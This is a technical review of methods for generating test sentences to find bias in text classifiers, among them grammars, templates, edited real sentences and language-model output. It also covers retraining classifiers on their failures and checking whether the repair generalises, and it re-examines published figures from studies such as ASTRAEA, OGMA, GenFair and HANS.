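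### Checking edits with a parser

Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HINTER*, edit real sentences to look for bias that depends on two attributes at once, such as race and gender. Their tool works as follows:

1. It takes a sentence from a dataset and looks for words from a dictionary of pairs such as "man" and "woman". The dictionary comes from a collection of 150,000 social media posts.
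2. If the sentence contains words for two different attributes, the tool makes three copies, two with one word replaced and one with both replaced.
3. It parses the original and the altered sentence, and keeps the test only if their dependency structures are similar. (A dependency structure records which word each word belongs to.)
4. It compares the answers. If the answer changes only when both words are replaced, the error counts as hidden, since testing one attribute at a time would have missed it.

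One example is an unfavourable film review that mentions "people" and "British moviegoers". GPT-3.5 still labelled it negative when the tool changed only "people" to "trans women" or only "British" to "Pakistani", but labelled it positive when the tool made both changes.

Souani and colleagues report that, across 18 models, 14.6% of the generated tests revealed a bias involving two attributes, and 16.6% of those errors were hidden. They also report that the parser check reduced the number of invalid tests about tenfold.

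A hidden error doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats the combination in a special way. Suppose a classifier returns "negative" for scores below zero, a review scores −0.3, and each replacement adds 0.2. One replacement gives −0.1 and leaves the label unchanged, while both together give +0.1 and change it, even though the two effects just add up. If the classifier returns scores, the tester can check whether the effects add up. Otherwise, the tester can replace two socially neutral words in the same sentences and see how often that changes the label.

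The parser check also can't detect whether a replacement preserves the meaning. In another of the published examples, the tool changes "so funny and cute" to "so funny and manly" in a review of *The Aristocats*. Both words are adjectives, so the structure stays the same. But "cute" is praise for a cartoon about cats, and it is unclear whether "manly" is.

With a grammar, the parser check is mostly unnecessary, because a word can be replaced only by an alternative from the same rule. A tester can also test two attributes at once by varying two symbols. But the grammar can't supply the rest of the film review, which is the kind of ordinary, untidy text in which users will mention these groups.

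### Asking a language model

Language models can write natural sentences without a dataset. In *TestAug*, Yang, Haque and colleagues had developers annotate a few templates and used GPT-3 to write most of the tests. *AutoTestForge* aims to remove the manual work altogether.

Reliable labels for the new sentences are hard to get. In *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey of tests that language models write for ordinary software, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out that a grammar defines which inputs are allowed but not necessarily what the program should do with them. The same is true of a request to a language model. They also stress that the expected result should come from somewhere other than the program under test. For example, if a sorting function wrongly modifies its input, a test copied from that function's behavior may treat the mistake as correct.

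The equivalent problem arises when a language model generates a "negative" sentence to test a classifier built on the same model. If the sentence isn't actually negative, the classifier may make the same mistake and label it negative, so the test passes. It is better for people, or at least a different model, to label the sentences without access to the intended label. Automatic filtering isn't enough, since both language-model filters described earlier let some faulty items through.

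A language model asked to write both sentences of a fairness pair may change more than the sensitive word. A tester can keep the model's natural wording and control exactly what differs by asking the model for sentences with a blank and using an ordinary program to fill it in. For example, the model might write "After the meeting, ___ slammed the door and refused to speak to anyone", and the program would insert "the CEO", "the cleaner" and other occupations. With 200 such sentences and 40 occupations, there are 8,000 tests, but the tester has to read only the 200 sentences and a sample with the blanks filled in.

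These 8,000 tests still cover only 200 contexts. If 300 pairs fail, the tester should check whether the failures come from many sentences or just two or three.

### ASTRAEA compared with CheckList and MT-NLP

Soremekun and colleagues ran CheckList's sentences through six sentiment systems that they had also tested with ASTRAEA. (CheckList's fairness tests are in its code repository rather than its paper, as Lee and colleagues note.) The numbers of failures are in parentheses:

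| System | ASTRAEA | CheckList |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford CoreNLP | 8% (1,416) | 5% (656) |
| VaderSentiment | 11% (1,574) | 4% (442) |
| NLTK-Vader | 10% (1,319) | 4% (442) |
| Google | 12% (2,172) | 11% (1,344) |
| TextBlob, pattern analysis | 8% (1,131) | 23% (2,846) |
| TextBlob, naive Bayes | 8% (1,138) | 23% (2,846) |

ASTRAEA had the higher failure rate on four of the six systems. Soremekun and colleagues also describe ASTRAEA as 1.03 times as effective as CheckList, apparently comparing the total number of failures. The figures above add up to 8,750 failures for ASTRAEA and 8,576 for CheckList, a ratio of 1.02. But ASTRAEA ran more tests, and CheckList had the higher average failure rate across the six systems, at 11.7% compared with 9.5%.

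The six systems also provide fewer than six independent comparisons. The two Vader programs implement the same rule-based scorer, and their CheckList counts are identical. The two TextBlob programs also have identical counts, although one uses pattern analysis and the other naive Bayes. Two different methods are very unlikely to fail exactly 2,846 tests each, so the experiment may have run one of them twice by mistake. With each pair counted once, ASTRAEA was ahead on three systems and CheckList on one.

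The ASTRAEA figure for Google comes from the directed phase, and the other figures probably do too. Soremekun and colleagues also report the random phase for Google, in which 1,893 of 17,711 tests (10.7%) failed. CheckList's failure rate works out to about 10.9%, so ASTRAEA's lead over the templates on Google's service came from the directed search, not the grammar.

The advantage over MT-NLP looks much larger. On Google's sentiment service, 12.3% of ASTRAEA's directed tests failed (2,172 of 17,713), compared with 0.46% of MT-NLP's tests (140 of 30,504), a factor of about 26. Random generation alone gives a factor of 23, so the directed search contributes little to the difference.

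But Soremekun and colleagues took the MT-NLP figures from that tool's own paper, so the two sets of tests may have run on different versions of Google's service, and the studies defined violations differently. The texts also differed. In "The CEO feels enraged", the occupation is a large part of the sentence. Changing one word in a longer text is less likely to change the label, even if the classifier treats the word the same way. ASTRAEA's total also seems to include the neutral sentences, such as those about seeing someone in the market, which failed most often across the sentiment systems. Six kinds of test with 3,000 iterations each would give 18,000 tests, close to the reported number, and the sentiment experiments have six kinds only if the neutral ones count.

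So the factor of 26 measures a difference between two whole test setups. To find out how much of the difference is due to the grammar, both setups would need the same oracle, the same version of the service and texts of similar length.

### GenFair's comparison on language models

More recent figures favour templates over grammars. Srinivasan and Abdel compared their tool GenFair with a template method and an ASTRAEA-style method, using 7,000 source tests for each. GenFair makes its tests in five steps:

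1. Fill 15 templates with combinations of three sensitive attributes, which gives 3,000 sentences. A typical one describes a middle-aged Hispanic woman who works as a senior engineer, has money problems and wants career advice.
2. Replace attribute values with values from other groups, for instance "Hispanic" with "Asian".
3. Intensify, negate or replace an attribute, for instance by changing "financial hardship" to "severe financial hardship".
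4. Move attributes to their extremes, such as from old to young or from no children to many.
5. Make a second version of each test by removing, replacing or reordering attributes. Send both versions to the language model and compare the emotional tone of the replies.

The program produced 37,000 source tests, and the experiment used the first 7,000. If the program works through its templates in order, those 7,000 tests may come from only a few templates.

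| Measure | GenFair | Templates | ASTRAEA-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different tones, GPT-4 | 73% | 54% | 39% |
| Pairs with different tones, LLaMA 3 | 69% | 51% | 36% |
| Variety of sentence structure | 10.1 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Variety of meaning | 76.7 | 60.7 | 24.8 |
| Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | 291 | 116 | 6,722 |
| Coherence of meaning (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

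Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, in this case GPT-2. According to the abstract, GenFair beat both baselines on coherence, but the templates did better on both coherence measures.

The ASTRAEA-style baseline is a poor stand-in for ASTRAEA because it has a single sentence frame, whereas ASTRAEA's sentiment grammar has 48 production rules. The frame describes how a person "who is an" [occupation] "from an" [economic condition] feels or seems. Filling it literally with the listed values gives sentences like "The Buddhism Asian liberal, who is an teacher from an low-income, feels happy", which would explain the very high perplexity. ASTRAEA's actual sentences scored well with a grammar checker, so the low fluency comes from how this baseline was written, not from using a grammar.

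The baseline also lacks ASTRAEA's directed phase. Srinivasan and Abdel choose values with weighted probabilities, but do not describe using earlier failures to set the weights. In the original ASTRAEA study, the directed phase doubled the failure rate of the sentiment systems.

The sentences also give the language model different tasks. GenFair's example is a request for advice and the templates are questions, while the baseline's sentences state that someone is happy or sad. The tone of a reply to such a statement probably follows the emotion word, which is usually the same in both versions, so the two replies are less likely to differ in tone.

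The oracle also has problems. One of the eight relations pairs a male nurse who is recognized for exceptional care with a female nurse who is not, and requires the same tone for both, although a change of tone would be appropriate. The paper also gives the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another. At 0.7, two replies to the same message can differ in tone. If the tone of each reply were picked at random from the five emotions that Srinivasan and Abdel list, 80% of pairs would differ, so GenFair's 73% is not obviously evidence of bias.

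It is still fair to criticize small grammars for giving monotonous tests, and the single frame is a good example. But the experiment doesn't show that grammars are worse than templates at finding bias, and couldn't easily show it, because the baseline is itself a template.

### Which source suits which purpose

The choice depends on what the tester needs most.

Templates and grammars are best for controlling a single feature, because the tester decides exactly what changes. Templates are quicker for two or three sentence structures, but a grammar is worth the extra work when many structures share the same parts.

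**Known labels.** For simple sentences, the tester can build the label into a template or grammar. For longer text, it is safer to start with a human-labeled dataset and edit its examples in ways that can't change the label. Labels that a language model assigns to its own sentences need an independent check.

Real sentences come closest to what users write, especially if the service's own users wrote them. Sentences from a language model are the next best option. Short generated sentences may fall outside the classifier's intended use.

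**Private data.** A hospital may not be allowed to send patients' messages to an outside classifier, and replacing names or occupations doesn't make them anonymous. A grammar can imitate the kinds of requests patients send without containing anyone's words. If the tester asks a language model to write similar messages, the prompt shouldn't include real ones either.

**Effort.** A published suite like HateCheck takes the least work if one exists for the task. ASTRAEA's grammars each took under an hour to write. Lee and colleagues wrote each of their descriptions in under three minutes, but they could copy patterns from existing templates and already had labelled datasets. When a language model generates the sentences, most of the work is checking them.

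**Reproducibility.** A tester can recreate a random suite exactly from the grammar, the program that generates sentences from it, and the random seed. A language model may change or become unavailable, so the tester should save every sentence it generates. Published suites make it easy to compare classifiers, but developers may train on them, deliberately or not. A grammar can supply new sentences for each test, although a classifier may also learn the patterns of a published grammar.

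Failure rates are a poor guide for choosing between sources of test sentences, just as they are for choosing between search methods. A more useful comparison is to confirm the faults found with each source and count how many the sources have in common.

Suppose the templates reveal 12 faults and the grammar reveals 10, with 6 in common. The templates revealed 6 of the 10 faults found with the grammar, or 60%. If they revealed 60% of all faults, there are 12/0.6 = 20 in total. The two sources together revealed 16, which leaves about 4 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that a fault found with one source is no more likely to be found with the other. In practice, some faults are easy to find with any source, so the true number is probably higher.

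## Retraining on the failures and checking the repair

A tester who finds a fault in a commercial service can only report it to the provider, but someone who controls the classifier can add correctly labelled sentences to its training data and retrain it. The new version will almost certainly do better on sentences from the same grammar, but it is harder to find out whether it also does better on other sentences.

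The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside some of the grammar's words and sentence structures for testing.
2. Take the confirmed failures, or generate new sentences around the words that caused them, and label them.
3. Decide how many to add.
4. Mix them with the original training data and retrain.
5. Run the old and the new version on sentences that neither has seen.

### Labels and balance

If the grammar specifies the correct label for each sentence it generates, no one has to label the sentences by hand. Otherwise people should label them, because a classifier learns wrong labels as readily as right ones. A sentence like "the monkey shot Bob" has no correct topic, so it is better to leave it out of the training data or, if the service allows it, to train the classifier to return no label.

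A tester can also train on a fairness failure without deciding which of the two answers is right. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, penalize the classifier when its predictions for the two versions differ. If it gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$ for the original sentence and $q_k$ for the altered one, the penalty is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k.$$

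If the classifier gives both versions 70% positive and 30% negative, the penalty is 0.61, even though the predictions agree. The penalty is zero only when the classifier is certain of the same label for both. A classifier that is certain every sentence is positive has a penalty of zero, so this kind of training also needs labelled examples.

Retraining on correctly labeled failures can introduce new errors if the labels are unbalanced. Suppose a classifier labels "The cleaner feels enraged" positive, and nearly all its other failures with "cleaner" are also negative sentences that it labeled positive. Adding 100 of these sentences to the training data with their correct negative labels may lead the classifier to associate "cleaner" with negative sentiment and start mislabeling "The cleaner feels happy". Adding as many positive sentences about cleaners, including ones it already classified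 correctly, removes that correlation from the training data.

The number of failures found for each fault also shouldn't determine how many new examples it gets. *Programming with Data* (2026), which describes a method for training language models, allots new examples to each subject in proportion to its share of the errors. That is reasonable for a fixed set of test questions, but after a directed search it would give most of the new examples to whichever fault the search happened to concentrate on. Giving each confirmed cause the same number of examples is a better starting point.

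### OGMA's experiment

Udeshi and Chattopadhyay couldn't retrain the commercial topic classifiers, so they used two small ones from scikit-learn, a free Python library: a linear model and a naive Bayes classifier. Both classified sentences by which of two toy grammars had produced them. One was the grammar about John, Mary and the dog, and the other produced sentences like "I shot an elephant".

They used OGMA to find sentences on which the two classifiers disagreed. They added a sample of these to the training data of one classifier, using the other's answers as labels, and retrained it. Then they ran the search again for 1,000 tests and averaged the results over 50 repetitions:

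| Failures added, relative to the training set | Disagreements per 1,000 tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 553 | 99.76% |
| 2% | 477 | 99.76% |
| 5% | 439 | 99.76% |
| 7% | 370 | 99.76% |
| 10% | 409 | 99.76% |
| 12% | 351 | 99.76% |
| 15% | 293 | 99.76% |
| 17% | 387 | 99.74% |
| 20% | 454 | 99.74% |
| 22% | 449 | 99.74% |
| 25% | 417 | 99.73% |

The best of the ten settings, 15%, reduced the disagreements by 47%. (The paper's introduction gives the reduction as up to 24%, but its results section gives 47%, which matches the table.) But the counts go up and down across the settings without an obvious pattern. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay repeated the search 50 times but apparently not the retraining, so each row may depend on a single sample of added sentences. The average over the ten settings, 405 disagreements or a reduction of 27%, is probably a better guide to what someone else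 would get.

The accuracy column is also odd because it has the same values for both classifiers at every setting, including the small drops at the end, although only one of them was supposed to change. Perhaps each was retrained in turn.

### Agreement is not correctness

The retrained classifier learned to give the other classifier's answers, whether or not they were right. The two classifiers are equally accurate and there are only two possible labels, so on sentences like those used to measure accuracy, each is wrong in half of the disagreements, like the two spam filters in the earlier example. If the added sentences were a random sample of those disagreements, half of their labels would be wrong. OGMA's sample isn't random, so the actual share of wrong labels could be higher or lower, but nothing in the experiment keeps it low.

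Borrowing labels also seems to have been unnecessary. Every sentence from the first toy grammar has "saw" or "ate" as its only verb, while every sentence from the second has "shot", "killed" or "wounded". If the test sentences came from these grammars, a program could have labelled each one correctly from its verb.

A directed failure rate, such as OGMA's 55%, is a poor estimate of how often users would see a wrong answer. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 0.24% of sentences can disagree on at most 0.48% of them, or about 5 in 1,000. OGMA found 553 disagreements in 1,000, more than 100 times as many, because its search stays near sentences that fail. Nearly halving the directed failure rate may therefore make no noticeable difference to users, and here the measured accuracy didn't improve.

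### ASTRAEA's experiment

Soremekun and colleagues retrained a sentiment classifier. Their procedure was better because they generated new sentences around the words that ASTRAEA had identified as troublesome and took the labels from the grammar. They made five retrained versions, adding sentences equal to 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of the original training data.

Fairness violations fell by 43% with 1% of added data, by 93% with 5%, and by 76% on average. Accuracy fell from 87% to an average of 85.58%, a drop that Soremekun and colleagues don't consider significant. But with 5% of added data, accuracy was 84.8%, which means 152 mistakes per 1,000 ordinary texts instead of 130, or 17% more. With 1%, accuracy was 86.2%, so the larger reduction in violations came with a larger drop in accuracy.

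A classifier can produce fewer violations after retraining and still treat occupations as unequally as before. Suppose it adds up a score for each word and labels a sentence positive if the total is above zero. "Enraged" counts −0.3, "CEO" −0.1 and "cleaner" +0.5. The enraged CEO then gets −0.4 and the enraged cleaner +0.2, so their labels differ, which is a violation. Retraining on many sentences with "enraged" might change that word's score to −2. Both sentences are now negative and the test passes, but "cleaner" still counts 0.6 more than "CEO". The difference will show up again in any sentence without a strong emotion word.

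A test on other sentences can detect this. Soremekun and colleagues used Winogender, a dataset originally made for studying gender bias in coreference resolution. They inserted the five or ten most troublesome words into its sentences and ran the old and new versions:

| Added training data | Failure rate, top 5 words | Reduction | Failure rate, top 10 words | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | – | 12.3% | – |
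| 1% | 8.5% | 41% | 7.3% | 41% |
| 2% | 8.5% | 41% | 8.9% | 28% |
| 3% | 11.6% | 19% | 9.6% | 22% |
| 4% | 7.4% | 49% | 5.3% | 57% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 76% | 3.0% | 75% |

The average reduction was 45% for both lists of words, compared with 76% on the grammar's own sentences. A good part of the repair therefore carried over to sentences with different structures, which is the strongest evidence for retraining in either study. Soremekun and colleagues conclude that more added data gives a larger reduction, but the version with 3% added data did worse than the one with 1%. Each setting had only one retrained version, so the effect of the amount can't be separated from chance.

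The new sentences reused words from the added data, so the experiment can't show whether the classifier improved on occupations missing from that data. The experiment also counted only differences between answers, so a version that had become more likely to give every unfamiliar sentence the same label would have done well too.

### Learning the pattern instead of the skill

Sentences generated from one grammar share many patterns unrelated to the skill they are supposed to teach. A classifier retrained on them can use any of these patterns to get the right answers, and it will then pass new tests from the same grammar without having learned the skill.

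Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, studied this with classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. These classifiers did worse on several sets of automatically altered examples than on ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues trained them further on a small number of altered examples and then tested them on both kinds:

| Alteration | Gap in accuracy after retraining | Accuracy on ordinary examples |
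|---|---|---|
| Second sentence ends with "and true is true" | Almost closed | Stayed high |
| Second sentence ends with "and false is not true" | Almost closed | Stayed high |
| Misspelled words | Mostly remained | Unchanged |
| First sentence ends with "and true is true" five times | Mostly remained | Unchanged |
| New examples that require reasoning about numbers | Closed | Fell substantially |

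For the first two alterations, 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the original training data, were enough to close over 90% of the gap for one of the classifiers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the original data lacked such sentences. Their explanation is plausible, but the added phrase is always the same, so the classifier only had to learn to ignore it.

The result for numbers is more suspicious because the same classifier closed the whole gap after 100 examples, which is very few for learning arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to label over 80% of the examples correctly. For example, 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the label "neither". A classifier that learns this rule looks repaired on the generated examples but makes new mistakes on ordinary ones.

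Leaving some sentence structures out of the training data gives a stricter test. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy et al., 2019) did this with HANS, a set of template-generated examples for the same task. HANS targets models that label one sentence as following from another whenever the other contains all its words. BERT, for example, was wrong every time on pairs like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

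Adding 30,000 similar examples, equal to about 8% of the original training data, fixed most of these failures. Ordinary accuracy rose slightly for BERT, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but fell from 72.4% to 66.0% for a simpler classifier that ignores word order.

When McCoy and colleagues left some of the templates out of the training data, BERT did well on some of the missing structures but got 0% on pairs where the second sentence did follow from a passive first sentence, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor". The training data still contained passives from which the second sentence did not follow, so BERT had probably learned to answer "doesn't follow" whenever it saw a passive. This is the same problem as with the 100 negative sentences about cleaners. On an outside dataset with different words, the added examples helped a lot with short sentences but only modestly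 with long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short. Most test grammars also produce mainly short sentences.

### Why one kind of new sentence isn't enough

*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) varied words and structures separately, again with BERT and the same task. One skill was recognizing that "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" mean the same thing. After further training, BERT handled verbs it hadn't seen in the new examples about as well as familiar ones. But it did worse on complex sentences after training on simple ones than after training on complex ones, a weakness that a test with only new words would have missed.

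The other skill was comparing numbers, and the pattern was reversed. BERT handled more complex sentences well. But when it was trained on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues suggest that it had mostly memorized pairs of numbers.

An earlier, ordinary check used different templates from the training data but the same range of numbers. BERT did nearly perfectly on it after training on 100,000 examples. The check did not reveal the problem at all, even though every sentence structure was new. Ordinary accuracy also fell, by up to 6.5% after training on the numbers and about 2% after training on the other skill.

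Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) found similar limits in hate speech detection. In *Checking HateCheck*, they trained BERT on tweets and then on part of HateCheck, leaving out one group of people, one type of test or one whole class of tests at a time. Accuracy improved on the missing groups and, to a lesser degree, on the missing types, but not on missing classes, such as all tests involving negation. The groups were probably easiest because HateCheck uses the same templates for all of them, much as a grammar uses the same structures for every occupation.

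The extra training also made BERT significantly worse at classifying tweets. For one harmless tweet, which asked for a scholarship with spaces between the letters, the probability of the correct label fell from 98% to 1%. HateCheck includes hateful sentences spaced this way because people do this to get past filters, and BERT had apparently learned to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate. The balance of labels may also have contributed, since 18 of HateCheck's 29 types of test use hateful sentences, but only 5% to 6% of the tweets were hateful.

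Mixing in the original training data limits this kind of damage. In their later study, Luz de Araujo and Roth compared training on the original data and then on the tests alone with training on a mixture of the two. Training on the tests alone greatly improved results on the kinds of test it covered, but some models learned to pass the tests while failing catastrophically on ordinary data. Training on the mixture prevented this and also gave better results on kinds of test left out of training.

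### Repairing language models

A classifier may now be a general language model instructed to choose a label, and such a model can be repaired in ways other than retraining. Most of the recent evidence comes from other tasks, so it is only a rough guide for classifiers.

Further training on a small number of failures can help. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), a study of automatic failure discovery, the benefit increased until about 150 to 200 examples and then shrank slightly, while performance on a general test set remained stable. *ProbeLLM* suggests that the benefit shrank because the failures were too similar, so adding more mainly reinforced local patterns. A tester whose search has produced 2,000 variants of one sentence should therefore train on a varied sample instead of all of them.

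Repairs that change only a small part of the model have done less well. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes attempts to fix mistakes that language models make when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning:

| Model | Repair | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Retrain three layers, 8% of the parameters | 11.3% |
| Llama-3 | Add a correction to the internal state | 12.2% |
| Qwen | Add a correction to the internal state | 7.2% |
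| Mistral | Add a correction to the internal state | 5.2% |
| Qwen | Edit selected weights directly | −1.1% |

The last method made things slightly worse, and most of the edited examples produced malformed output. Fixing one error can also create another nearby. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) describes a model that wrote "script" in a command where it should have written "job". All the repair methods corrected this, but two made the model write "job" too early, where it had previously been right.

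None of these three studies tests the easiest repair for a classifier, changing its prompt. The tester could add an instruction to ignore the person's occupation, or include a few corrected failures as examples. Either change takes minutes and is easy to undo. But five examples about cleaners, all labeled "negative", could mislead a model in a prompt just as they could in training, so the new prompt needs the same checks as a retrained model.

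### The checks a repair must pass

Udeshi and Chattopadhyay point out that a few examples may be enough to repair a classifier, but that checking the repair takes many more. A grammar makes the extra tests cheap, provided that the tester reserves the right material before retraining:

1. New words. If eight occupations cause trouble, use five for retraining and keep three for testing. Keeping only occupations that never caused trouble would be pointless, because there would be nothing to improve. Reserve some emotion words as well, since the classifier may have learned those instead.
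2. New structures. Train on "The cleaner feels enraged", for example, and test on "The cleaner made me feel enraged". Use familiar words here, so that a failure points to the structure.
3. A second grammar. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the first grammar writes one for the same skill, with longer sentences. This can expose habits that the first author didn't notice, such as always putting the emotion word at the end.
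4. Natural text. Run both versions on labelled texts that played no part in training, and count the texts that only one version gets right. Also insert the troublesome words into real sentences, as Soremekun and colleagues did with Winogender.
5. A control. Retrain a separate copy of the old version on equally many random sentences from the same grammar, with labels from the same source and in the same proportions.

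Detecting a small loss of accuracy on natural text can take thousands of examples. Suppose the new version gets 40 of 1,000 texts wrong that the old one got right, and gets 26 right that the old one got wrong. The net loss is 14 texts, or 1.4 percentage points, which is about the same as ASTRAEA's average loss. The standard error is roughly $\sqrt{40 + 26} \approx 8$ texts, so the loss could be due to chance. With 5,000 texts and the same proportions, the net loss is 70 texts and the standard error is about 18, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance.

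The control matters because a classifier trained on long reviews may improve just by seeing some short sentences. Neither OGMA nor ASTRAEA reports such a control for its retraining experiment, so neither can show that failing sentences improved the classifier more than random ones would have. It is best to retrain several times with each kind of sentence, using a different sample each time, because single runs can vary as much as ASTRAEA's did.

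Here are some invented failure rates from a complete set of checks (for natural text, the rate is the share of wrong labels):

| Test | Old version | Retrained on failures | Retrained on random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words and structures | 30% | 3% | 7% |
| New words | 30% | 8% | 9% |
| New structures | 30% | 24% | 25% |
| Second grammar | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| Natural text | 13% | 14% | 14% |

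The second and third rows show that the classifier handles new words but has mostly learned a few sentence structures, so the first row alone would overstate the repair. Retraining on failures was clearly better than retraining on random sentences only for the kind of test the classifier had been retrained on. In this case, the tester would do better to add more structures to the grammar and retrain on random sentences from it than to search for more failures in the old grammar.
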